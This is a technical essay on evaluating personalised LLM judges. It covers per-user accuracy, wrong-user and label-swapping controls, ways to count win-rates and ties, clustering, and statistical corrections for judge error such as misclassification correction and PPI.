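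The effect varied widely between annotators. In the paper's per-person scores for harmlessness, examples raised accuracy for 10 annotators and lowered it for 11. Three people gained between 18 and 41 points, which more than accounts for the average gain. For the other 18, accuracy fell by about one point on average.

Without examples, the judges did very badly on those three people, probably because the three often answered "neutral" and the judges almost never did. Annotators answered "neutral" in 43.9% of harmlessness judgements. The four models did so 1% to 2% of the time without examples and 10% to 20% with them. Much of the benefit of the examples may therefore have come from showing the judge that people often have no preference.

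### What the judge learned from the examples

A judge could learn from any annotator's examples that people are often neutral, so He and colleagues ran a wrong-user control. The judge predicted one annotator's answers from another annotator's examples, with everything else unchanged. Accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness, and both differences were statistically significant. The judge must therefore have learned more from the user's own examples than the format of the task and the general habits of annotators.

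| Number of examples | Harmlessness, own | Harmlessness, another's | Helpfulness, own | Helpfulness, another's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 45.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

He and colleagues write that the advantage of a person's own examples is absent with one example and grows with more, which they take as a sign of real personalisation. This pattern holds only for harmlessness. On helpfulness, a person's own examples were already four points better with just one. A little of that advantage may not come from the examples. Two helpfulness annotators almost never answered "neutral", so the researchers skipped the first step for them, which gave the judge a correct fact about those two people that the control lacked.

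The control also doesn't measure the gain over a generic judge. He and colleagues say in a conference poster that a different person's examples "help far less". On helpfulness, those examples made the judge less accurate. Accuracy was 47.1% with another annotator's examples and 49.6% with none, although the two figures come from slightly different sets of pairs. A good part of the 4.4-point gap therefore comes from the harm done by the other annotator's examples. A developer who runs this control also needs to run a generic judge, or the gap will make the history look more useful than it is.

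A judge could pass the wrong-user control just by learning each annotator's rating habits, such as nearly always choosing neutral. To test for this, He and colleagues compared PersonaJudge with a rule that ignores the responses and always gives the annotator's most frequent answer. On average, PersonaJudge scored 1.9 points lower than the rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. These results don't rule out that the judge learned little more than rating habits.

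This comparison is somewhat unfair to PersonaJudge because it uses the average of all 64 settings, including those with interface logs. The rule scored about 50% and 47%, well below the best setting's 58.1% and 55.8%, though picking the best of 64 settings favours PersonaJudge. With balanced sampling, the judge also couldn't see the information the rule depends on, since half the examples were neutral however often the person gave that answer. And the rule would be useless in a comparison with no tie option and shuffled responses, because people's preferences don't depend on which response is labelled A.

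He and colleagues also looked at cases in which an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged a pair. These made up 20% of harmlessness judgements and 23% of helpfulness judgements. A judge that had learned only the majority view would get all of them wrong. PersonaJudge got 36.7% of the harmlessness cases and 36.0% of the helpfulness cases right, so it was not simply imitating the consensus, but random guessing among three answers would get 33.3%.

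Calculations from the paper's other figures show how closely the judge followed annotators who disagreed with the majority. On harmlessness, the judge departed from the majority in about 59% of cases where the annotator did, and in 48% of cases where the annotator did not. On helpfulness, the figures were 57% and 42%. When both departed, the judge gave the annotator's answer 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These results are better than chance, but the judge may not have needed to know anything about the person to achieve them. People disagree most about close calls, and a generic judge would probably depart from the majority more often on those too. Running the wrong-user control on these cases alone would show how much of the effect is personal.

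He and colleagues call the individual signal "genuine but modest", which seems fair. It is hard to say how much better a judge could do, because the annotators never judged the same pair twice. If they would have repeated only 70% of their own choices, 58% would be a respectable score. They were also judging other people's conversations by an assigned standard, so the study is better evidence of how well a judge can predict someone's ratings than of how well it can predict which answer they would want for themselves.

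### Training the judge on the user's choices

A history of choices is useful only if the judge uses the information about which response the user chose each time. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with small reward models they had trained to score responses with four of a user's past pairs in the prompt. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history, using only swaps that reversed the correct answer for the new pair.

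The models changed their verdict in only 14% of the cases they had originally got right. If Ruth's history showed that she always picked the long answer to everyday questions, the models would usually still predict that she wanted the short one. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to pay attention to the labels. With the smaller of their two models, the share of changed verdicts rose from 7% to 9% on one dataset and fell from 21% to 8% on another.

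The models did make some use of the examples. On one dataset, the examples raised accuracy on the training data from about 49% to over 97%, but accuracy on new requests was only 52% to 53%. Such a gap usually means memorisation, so the models had probably learned to recognise training cases from the examples without learning what the users liked. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts such as the questions a user had asked before.

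Their alternative, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), adjusts some of the model's weights for each user. It works as follows:

1. The model processes the chosen and rejected responses from a past pair separately. Inside the model, a list of numbers represents each response. Call these lists k⁺ for the chosen response and k⁻ for the rejected one.
2. The program changes a matrix of weights, W, to W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ. Here v is a direction derived from the part of the model that produces the score, and η sets the size of the change. The program does this in every sixth layer.
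3. It repeats the change for each past pair and then leaves the history out of the prompt.
4. The model scores the two new responses with the changed weights, and the higher score wins. For the next user, the program starts again from the original weights.

If a single layer is changed, the score of a new response represented by k moves in proportion to the sum of (k⁺ − k⁻)·k over all the past pairs. The score rises if the response resembles those the user chose and falls if it resembles those the user rejected. Swapping the labels swaps k⁺ and k⁻, which exactly reverses the adjustment, but the verdict can stay the same if the original scores were far apart. In the swapping test, P-TTT's verdict changed 78% of the time.

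The method doesn't work on an untrained judge, so Wang and colleagues first had to train the whole model on many users' choices. After that, P-TTT ran about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a model with the examples in its prompt, and at least six times as fast as ordinary fine-tuning for each user.

The strongest competing method was Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One Adapts to Any*. It scores a response with a few functions that all users share, and uses a person's past choices to adjust each function's weight. The table shows accuracy on three datasets of simulated users, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

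| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Four past pairs in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

P-TTT also came first on all three datasets with a Qwen model half that size.

### Real users and larger judges

The simulated users are much simpler than people, and they never choose by mistake or change their minds. UF-P-2 has two users, one who always prefers the response rated higher for helpfulness and one who always prefers the response rated higher for honesty. UF-P-4 adds a user who judges by instruction following and another who judges by truthfulness. In both, the same users appear in training and testing, so the model only has to recognise which of the two or four it has been given. PersonalLLM is harder because it has 120 users,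 20 of whom are absent from the training data. Each prefers whichever response scores higher on a particular mixture of ten reward models.

Wang and colleagues did not test P-TTT on real people, but other researchers have tested Meta Reward Modeling on them. On UF-P-2, it beat a model with no user information by about 20 points. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues report 65.3%, compared with 64.4% for a model trained on the same kind of data without personalisation. On a dataset of people choosing between summaries of Reddit posts, the scores were 69.6% and 67.8%. Even these small gains may be overstated, because the personalised model used a newer base model than the unpersonalised one appears to have used. With the older base model, it scored 64.9% and 68.8%. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also tried the method on PRISM, where it gained nothing with an 8B model and lost about a point with a 3B one.

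One reason for the difference is that real people agree with each other more. The two users in UF-P-2 want such different things that a model without user information does no better than chance, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. In Cai and colleagues' test on PRISM, a model that has learned what people generally like is already right 64% of the time. P-TTT leads a model without user information by 25 points on UF-P-2 but by six on UF-P-4, where that model scores higher than it does on UF-P-2. With real users, a gain of a few points seems more likely than one of 25.

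It is also unclear whether large judges would fail the label-swapping test as badly. The models in Wang and colleagues' study had half a billion and one billion parameters, and research on simpler tasks suggests that larger models are better at following swapped labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave models examples with reversed labels, such as positive film reviews marked "negative", and found that only larger models could follow them. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched reversed labels on two sets of film reviews only about 52% of the time. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), however, found that training models to follow instructions, which nearly all LLM judges have had, weakened their ability to follow reversed labels. Further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored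 it.

Training a larger model to use a history in its prompt may also work. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that off-the-shelf models struggled to infer preferences from past feedback, while fine-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters did better. The preferences in that study were also synthetic. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the overview of the annotator competition, describes an entry called Opt-ICL that combined the two approaches using data from real annotators. Its developers first trained a model on more than 40 datasets in which people disagreed, and then on each competition dataset with individual annotators' examples in the prompt.

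A developer can run the swapping test on any judge without training anything. For Ruth, the developer would exchange the chosen and rejected responses in all six examples and ask the judge about the interview again. One unchanged verdict proves little, since her mortgage choice already points the other way. But if the verdicts for hundreds of users hardly change when their choices are reversed, the judge is not using those choices.

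## Computing a win-rate and allowing for judge error

After a judge has compared a few hundred pairs of responses, the developer computes a win-rate from its verdicts. The counting method can change the result by several percentage points, and the judge's mistakes can change it by much more.

### Counting wins, losses and ties

Suppose a personalised assistant wins 80 of 200 comparisons with a generic one, loses 40 and ties 80. There are several ways to summarise this:

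| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win-rate, ties as half a win | (80 + 40) ÷ 200 | 60% |
| Win-rate, ties dropped | 80 ÷ 120 | 67% |
| Win-to-loss ratio | 80 ÷ 40 | 2 |
| Win difference | (80 − 40) ÷ 200 | 20 points |
| Wins as a share of all comparisons | 80 ÷ 200 | 40% |

The last measure, which *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) uses to rank AI agents, is only slightly misleading when ties are rare, as they are in that paper. Here, a win-rate of 40% looks like a defeat, although the other assistant won only 20% of the comparisons and the remaining 40% were ties.

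If ties are dropped, a win-to-loss ratio of R equals a win-rate of R ÷ (R + 1), so a ratio of 2 is 67%. Counting each tie as half a win multiplies this win-rate's distance from 50% by the share of comparisons that were not ties. In the example, that share is 60%, so the distance falls from 16.7 points to 10 and the win-rate is 60%. A reader needs the number of ties to make this conversion.

Dropping ties makes an advantage look larger. Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare each treated patient with each untreated one. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* describes a heart trial in which the treatment won 37% of pairs and lost 25%. The ratio of wins to losses was 1.48, but it fell to 1.28 when each side received half the ties. These ratios correspond to win-rates of 60% and 56%. In another trial, 76% of pairs were ties and the win difference (wins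 minus losses) was only 1.9 points. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* therefore recommends reporting the win difference beside the ratio.

Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that the two systems are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that draws on sites like Chatbot Arena depend more on the request than on how close the models are in ability. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared ties on only 4.25% of single-turn requests, and the judges in the earlier sections also seldom declared them. The safest course is to publish the numbers of wins, losses and ties, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

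Judging each pair in both orders gives two verdicts to combine. The MT-Bench rule records a tie unless the same response wins both times, whereas *Before the Action* (2026) averages the two verdicts. If a response wins once and loses once, both methods give it half a point. If it wins once and ties once, averaging gives it three-quarters of a point and the MT-Bench rule gives it half.

Reversing the order of the responses doesn't make the judge more accurate. A judge that always picked the first response would produce a win-rate of exactly 50%, so a developer should also report how often reversing the order changed the verdict.

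### Users and comparisons

Some users contribute many more comparisons than others. Suppose a test has ten users. Eight of them have ten comparisons each, and the personalised assistant wins five of each user's ten. The other two have 60 comparisons each, and it wins 42 of each user's 60. The win-rate over all 200 comparisons is 62%, but the average of the ten users' win-rates is 54%.

The average over comparisons estimates how often the personalised response is better across all requests. The average over users estimates how well the assistant does for a typical user. The two differ when results depend on how much data each user contributes, which medical statisticians call informative cluster size. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* gives the example of large and small hospitals that differ in staff experience. Win-rates for personalised responses are likely to vary in a similar way,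 because an assistant has more history for its heavy users. A developer who reports only the average over comparisons could miss that most users gain nothing.

Having several comparisons per user also makes the result less certain than the total number suggests. If Ruth likes short answers, her ten verdicts will tend to favour the same assistant, so they provide less information than one verdict from each of ten people. Survey researchers measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

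design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of comparisons per user, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same user. Suppose 50 users provide ten comparisons each and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 500 comparisons are equivalent to about 263 independent ones. The 95% interval is about six percentage points either side of the win-rate, compared with 4.4 if the developer ignores the clustering. For an observed win-rate of 54%, the interval runs from 48% to 60%, so the win-rate is not clearly above 50%.

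Adding users narrows the interval more than adding comparisons per user. Doubling the number of users would narrow it to 4.3 points either side, while doubling the comparisons per user would narrow it to 5.3. Even unlimited comparisons from the same 50 users would narrow it only to about 4.4.

The developer can calculate the standard error without knowing ρ. If each user has the same number of comparisons, it is the standard deviation of the users' win-rates divided by the square root of the number of users. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for when the groups, here users, differ in size. The formula adds a term to the usual variance, based on the products of the deviations from the mean for each pair of results in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this raised the standard error for Anthropic's models from 0.44 to 1.34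 points. The method needs enough groups, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum. For smaller tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that includes the grouping.

### How judge errors change the win-rate

These intervals cover only the luck of which users and requests were in the test. They don't cover the judge's mistakes. To see the effect of those, suppose that neither the judge nor the user can declare a tie, and define three quantities:

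- w is the true win-rate, meaning the share of comparisons in which the user prefers the personalised response.
- s is the chance that the judge picks the personalised response when the user prefers it.
- f is the chance that the judge picks the personalised response when the user prefers the other one.

The judge correctly picks the personalised response in a share sw of all comparisons and wrongly picks it in a share f(1 − w). The observed win-rate is the sum:

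observed = sw + f(1 − w)

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) derived this formula for LLM judges in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*. Epidemiologists have long used it with imperfect tests to estimate how common a disease is. They call s the test's sensitivity and 1 − f its specificity.

Two invented judges show what can happen. The first makes errors evenly in both directions, and the second leans heavily towards personalised responses.

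| Per 100 comparisons | Even errors | Leans towards personalised |
|---|---|---|
| s and f | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| User prefers the personalised response | 70 | 45 |
| Judge picks it correctly | 42 | 40.5 |
| Judge picks it wrongly | 12 | 38.5 |
| Observed win-rate | 54% | 79% |
| Agreement with users | 60% | 57% |

The first judge makes a large advantage look close to zero, and the second makes a loss look like an overwhelming win. Both agree with users about equally often, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show which kind of error a win-rate contains.

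Rearranging the formula makes the pattern clearer:

observed = f + (s − f)w

As the true win-rate goes from 0% to 100%, the observed win-rate goes only from f to s. With the second judge, an assistant whose personalised responses no user preferred would still score 70%. The observed and true rates match only when w = f ÷ (1 − s + f), which is 50% for the first judge and 87.5% for the second. The judge overstates the personalised assistant's win-rate below that point and understates it above.

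A larger test doesn't fix this. With the second judge, more comparisons narrow the interval around 79% when the true win-rate is 45%. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) calculated 90% intervals for 73 models' win-rates on Chatbot Arena, treating an LLM judge's votes as human votes. The intervals contained the true human win-rate for only 19% of the models.

### Correcting the win-rate

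If s and f are known, the developer can solve the formula for w:

w = (observed − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the first judge, (54 − 40) ÷ 0.2 gives 70%. For the second, (79 − 70) ÷ 0.2 gives 45%.

The correction makes the interval much wider. With these judges, a change of five points in the true win-rate moves the observed one by only one point, so the correction multiplies any sampling error in the observed rate by five, or by 1 ÷ (s − f) in general. In the earlier example of 50 users, the observed 54% had an interval of six points either side. The corrected estimate is 70% with an interval of 30 points either side, from 40% to 100%.

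This calculation assumes s and f are known exactly, but small errors in them also affect the result. If the developer puts the second judge's f at 0.74 instead of 0.70, the corrected win-rate drops from 45% to 31%. An observed win-rate of 60% from that judge would give a corrected rate of −50%, which is impossible and a sign that the values of s and f are wrong for this test. If s equals f, the judge's picks are unrelated to the user's preferences and no correction is possible.

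### Estimating the errors from users' choices

To estimate s and f, the developer needs a sample of pairs that the users have judged themselves. Suppose users judge 200 randomly selected pairs and prefer the personalised response in 90. If the judge picks it in 81 of those 90 pairs and in 77 of the other 110, then s is 0.9 and f is 0.7. The developer can use these figures to correct the judge's win-rate on pairs that no user has judged.

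Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this approach, known as misclassification correction, and show how to calculate an interval for it. In slightly simplified form, the variance of the corrected win-rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + w²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − w)²f(1 − f)/m₀] ÷ (s − f)²

where p is the observed win-rate on n pairs without a user's choice. Users preferred the personalised response in m₁ of the labelled pairs and the other response in m₀. The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainty in p, s and f. Running the judge on more pairs shrinks only the first, so the number of labels limits how precise the result can be.

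Lee and colleagues tested the method on six older models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as labels. The correction removed most of the bias. The 95% intervals contained the true win-rate 95% to 99% of the time and extended about 9 to 13 points on either side of the estimate.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels to correct the judge's win-rate without estimating s and f. It subtracts the users' win-rate from the judge's on the labelled pairs, then subtracts that difference from the judge's win-rate on the rest. In the example, the judge picked the personalised response in 158 of the 200 labelled pairs (79%) and users picked it in 90 (45%), a difference of 34 percentage points. If the judge's win-rate on the other pairs is also 79%, the corrected estimate is 45%.

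Plain PPI gives the judge full weight however unreliable it is. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the users' own win-rate and adjusts it by a fraction of the gap between the judge's results on the two sets of pairs:

w = users' win-rate on labelled pairs + λ(judge's win-rate on other pairs − judge's win-rate on labelled pairs)

The program sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the users' choices.

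The next table compares the methods for a true win-rate of 45%, with 200 labelled pairs and 500 unlabelled pairs. It shows the expected half-width of each method's 95% interval, calculated from the standard variance formulas assuming all comparisons are independent.

| Method | Judge with s = 0.9, f = 0.7 | Judge with s = 0.9, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' 200 choices, no judge | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |
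| Misclassification correction | 33 points | 7.5 points |
| PPI | 8.6 points | 6.2 points |
| PPI++ | 6.7 points | 5.1 points |

With the weak judge, the 500 extra verdicts are almost no help. Two of the three corrections give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge, and PPI++ improves on that by only 0.2 points. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps, but only with the two PPI methods.

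Tests on real votes show much the same. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes as labels, or 41 to 49 per pair. Misclassification correction gave 90% intervals with a total width of 76 to 96 points, too wide to be of practical use. PPI gave 35 to 44 points and PPI++ 27 to 30. The ordinary formula would give about 25 points from the same votes with no judge, so it isn't clear that the judges added anything.

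With 100 human labels, one of the best methods in *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reduced the mean squared error of a model's win-rate by 2.4% compared with using the labels alone. Plain PPI with raw judge scores made the error hundreds of times larger, because the scores were on a different scale from the votes.

If a judge is equally likely to err in either direction and has unlimited pairs to judge, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that misclassification correction beats human labels alone only when the judge agrees with humans more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier.

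*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for when a judge is good enough for PPI methods. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. If errors are equally likely in either direction and the win-rate is near 50%, these thresholds equal about 82% and 72% agreement. Most of the personalised judges in the earlier sections score below 72%, although many of those scores come from pairs chosen to be hard.

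A developer with a typical personalised judge and choices from 200 users would therefore do about as well reporting the choices alone. The choices are still useful as labels for checking whether the judge's errors favour one system. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 labels, which is a minimum rather than a target. With 15 choices and no judge, the interval extends about 25 points either side of the estimated win-rate.

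Clustering affects the labels as well. If the 200 choices come from 20 users, the intervals in the table are too narrow. One solution is to resample whole users with replacement a thousand or more times, repeat the entire calculation for each sample, and see how much the result varies. Arawjo warns that such bootstrap intervals are unreliable in small samples, so this method requires a good number of users.

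### When error rates differ between systems

s and f describe how a judge handles a particular pair of systems, so values measured for one version of an assistant may not hold for the next. Suppose the second judge has s = 0.9 and f = 0.7 for the current assistant. The next version mentions users' personal details less often, and f falls to 0.6. If the true win-rate is still 45%, the observed one falls from 79% to 73.5%. Correcting with the old values of s and f gives 17.5%, and the developer wrongly concludes that the new version is much worse.

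Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Two LLM judges marked Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points |
| Judges' raw grades | −12 to −13 points |
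| Misclassification correction with shared error rates | −22 to −33 points |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +13 to +15 points |

Correcting with shared error rates made the mistake worse, and the 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong answer appeared well supported. PPI++ got the direction right but greatly overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each system, with an interval, and weakening the conclusion if the values are low or differ clearly between systems.

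Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that the problem also affects pairwise comparisons. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, s − f was 0.46 for Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.14 for Claude against Qwen3. Each estimate comes from fewer than 50 votes, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

Judge error can also affect a comparison between two win-rates, such as those of an old and a new version against the same generic assistant. The errors cancel only if they shift both win-rates by the same amount. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested an automatic scorer that looked for made-up claims in chatbot answers after different follow-up prompts. The scorer matched the reference labels 92% of the time overall, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. In a larger set of answers, the difference between two prompts was 9.3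 points according to the scorer and 2.3 according to the reference labels. Another LLM produced those labels, so the study shows that uneven errors can distort a comparison, but not which difference was right.

### When error rates differ between users

A judge may be accurate for users with long, consistent histories and poor for everyone else. This doesn't bias the overall win-rate if the developer picks the labelled pairs at random from the whole test, because the labels then give the right average values of s and f (PPI doesn't need these values). But the averages can't correct the win-rate of one user or group, which requires labels from that user or group.

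Random selection is difficult because users can decline to take part. Those who agree to judge extra pairs are probably heavier users, and they may like personalised responses more than other users do. Each method depends on a different assumption about the users who didn't take part.

Misclassification correction still works if the users who supplied the labels have different preferences from the rest, as long as s and f are the same for both groups. Suppose the true win-rate is 45% among the users who supplied the second judge's labels and 70% in the rest of the test. The judge reports 84% for the rest, and the formula corrects this to 70%. PPI subtracts the 34-point overestimate measured on the labelled pairs and gets 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer misclassification correction for this reason. If s and f also differ between the two groups, both methods fail.

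*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for cases where the people who supply labels differ from the target users. It combines two models. The first predicts a person's rating from their characteristics, the response, and the rating given by an LLM judge playing a person with those characteristics. The second gives more weight to ratings from the kinds of people who are underrepresented among the labellers. The final estimate is the average predicted rating for the target users plus the average prediction error on the labelled data, weighted by the second model. This estimate is valid if either model is good enough. In tests partly based on PRISM, the method's confidence intervals remained reliable under more severe sampling bias than those of other PPI methods.

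The method assumes that participants and non-participants with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, give the same response the same rating. That may be reasonable for ratings of safety or toxicity, but it is less plausible for personal taste, because demographics and stated traits predict so little about which response someone will prefer. If volunteers like personalised responses more than other people of the same age, sex and education do, weighting by those characteristics will not remove the difference.

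## How the user's history changes which response wins

Adding users' histories to a judge's prompt can change the win-rate even when the responses stay the same. The change may come from the information about each user, or just from having a history in the prompt. A developer can separate the two effects by running the judge on the same response pairs three times.

### Judging the same pairs three times

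The developer collects a fixed set of pairs, each with one response from a personalised assistant and one from a generic assistant. The same judge compares every pair with no history in its prompt, then with the user's own history, then with another user's history. Everything else in the prompt stays the same. An invented test with 400 pairs and no ties might give these results:

| History in the judge's prompt | Personalised assistant's win-rate |
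|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Another user's | 63% |
| The user's own | 68% |

Showing the judge any history raises the win-rate for personalised responses by eight points, and showing it the right user's history adds another five. Without the middle row, a developer would probably attribute all 13 points to the judge's knowledge of the users.

The eight points could have several causes. Including a history in the prompt suggests that personal taste matters, which may make the judge favour any response that looks tailored. A stranger's history also contains some information about Ruth's preferences, because people share many tastes. If most users in the test like short answers, another user's choices will often match Ruth's.

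It helps to compare the verdicts pair by pair. Suppose that replacing another user's history with the right one moves 40 verdicts to the personalised response and 20 away from it. The net gain is 20 of 400, or five points. Its 95% interval has a half-width of

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

where b and c are the numbers of verdicts that moved in each direction and n is the number of pairs. This gives 3.8 points either side. Treating the two win-rates as separate samples would give 6.6 points, and the interval would include zero. Several pairs per user would widen both intervals, so the developer should then resample whole users. Some verdicts also change when nothing in the prompt does, because many judges sample their answers at random. Running one condition twice shows how many.

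A higher win-rate doesn't mean that the judge has become more accurate, since the history can change both of the judge's error rates. Suppose users prefer the personalised response in 60 of every 100 pairs. The table compares a judge without history to two judges with it:

| Per 100 pairs | No history | History helps | History misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the personalised response when the user prefers it | 39 of 60 | 54 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
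| Picks the personalised response when the user prefers the other | 16 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Win-rate | 55% | 68% | 68% |
| Agreement with users | 63% | 80% | 62% |

Both histories raise the win-rate by 13 points, but only one makes the judge better at predicting what users want. Giving the judge another user's history can't show whether its predictions have improved, because a judge can depend heavily on the right history and still misread it. To find out, the developer needs the users' own choices on some of the pairs.

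### Choosing the other user

The gap between the right history and the wrong one depends on whose history the developer uses as the wrong one. Replacing Ruth's history with a random user's changes the topics as well as the person, because Ruth's choices concern eggs, emails and a mortgage, while the random user's might concern Python and football.

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured how much this matters. Their small language model sorted news articles into 15 categories with the help of six earlier articles from the user's history. They kept the model fixed and replaced only the history:

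| History | Accuracy | Points below the user's own |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Assembled from other users' articles to match in category and text | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| None | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |

The model did ten points better with the user's own history than with a random history, the usual control. Its advantage over a history with matching content was less than one point. More than half of the ten-point gap arose because the random history made the model do worse than it did with no history at all. He et al. saw similar harm on helpfulness from another annotator's examples.

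Topic probably matters more in this task than in judging chatbot responses, because a user's past categories are a strong clue to the next one, but it can still affect a judge. If another user's history is irrelevant to the request, the judge may ignore it or become confused, and either would make the right history look more valuable. If the history comes from a similar user instead, that user may share Ruth's tastes, so the gap would understate what her own choices contribute. Reporting the win-rate with both kinds of history gives a range.

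A random version of the earlier label-swapping test keeps Ruth's history but scrambles her preferences. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) does this with people's ratings of coats and films, keeping the items each person rated but shuffling the ratings among them. For each of Ruth's six choices, a program could swap the chosen and rejected responses with 50% probability. If the win-rate across many users stays at 68%, their choices did not raise it.

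Deleting the history from a judge trained on histories can exaggerate the history's benefit, because the judge may then perform worse than one that never had histories. In Romanova and colleagues' test, the user's own history added 4.8 points compared with hiding it from the same model, but only 2.3 points compared with a model trained without histories. The test users should also be absent from the judge's training data. In a separate experiment, a user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for users in the training data. For other users, the difference was 0.65 points, which was within the margin of error.

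### The closest published tests

No published study appears to report win-rates for personalised responses under all three conditions. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) has the most similar design, but it tested search results. Six language models rated how relevant documents were to a query, using either a standard prompt or one that assigned them a role. For the query "should teachers notify parents about state testing?", one matching role was a single parent whose child was stressed by too many tests, and the deliberately mismatched role was a nightclub interior designer.

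The ratings usually stayed close to those from the standard prompt, although some roles made the models stricter or more lenient. The ranking of search systems hardly changed with the larger models but was less stable with the smaller ones. The roles were invented, not taken from real users' histories. The effect on a personalised win-rate could be larger, since judging whether a document is relevant depends less on taste than choosing between two chatbot responses does.

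In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 47 Spotify listeners each compared two short lists of podcast episodes from different recommendation systems. GPT-4.1 compared the same lists, using either a summary of the person's last 90 days of listening or the raw record. It agreed with 31 listeners when it had the summary and 29 when it had the raw record, a difference too small to show which form is better. The researchers didn't test GPT-4.1 without information about the listener, so their results don't show how many of the 31 it would have agreed with anyway.

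### How much a persona can move the win-rate

The largest measured effect comes from a study of "vibe-testing", the informal practice of trying out a model on your own tasks and judging how its answers feel. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, automated this for coding in three steps:

1. A language model turns a short description of a user into a profile. One part describes how the user would phrase a request, and the other describes what they value in an answer.
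2. A language model rewrites programming problems from a standard benchmark as that user might ask them.
3. Two models answer, and LLM judges who have the user's profile compare the answers on seven qualities, such as clarity and fit with the user's work. A correct program beats an incorrect one. Otherwise, the model with the better weighted result on the seven qualities wins.

The researchers wrote four personas, from a beginner to an advanced developer. As a control, they reworded the problems without adding anything personal. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won on 100 problems. Ties made up 3% or less of the results.

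| Opponent and prompts | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, neutral rewording | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, personalised | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, original | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, personalised | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |

In the rows with original prompts, the problems and, apparently, the answers are the same in every column, and only the persona in the judge's prompt changes. Against GPT-OSS-20B, that change alone moves GPT-5.1's win-rate from 1% to 91%.

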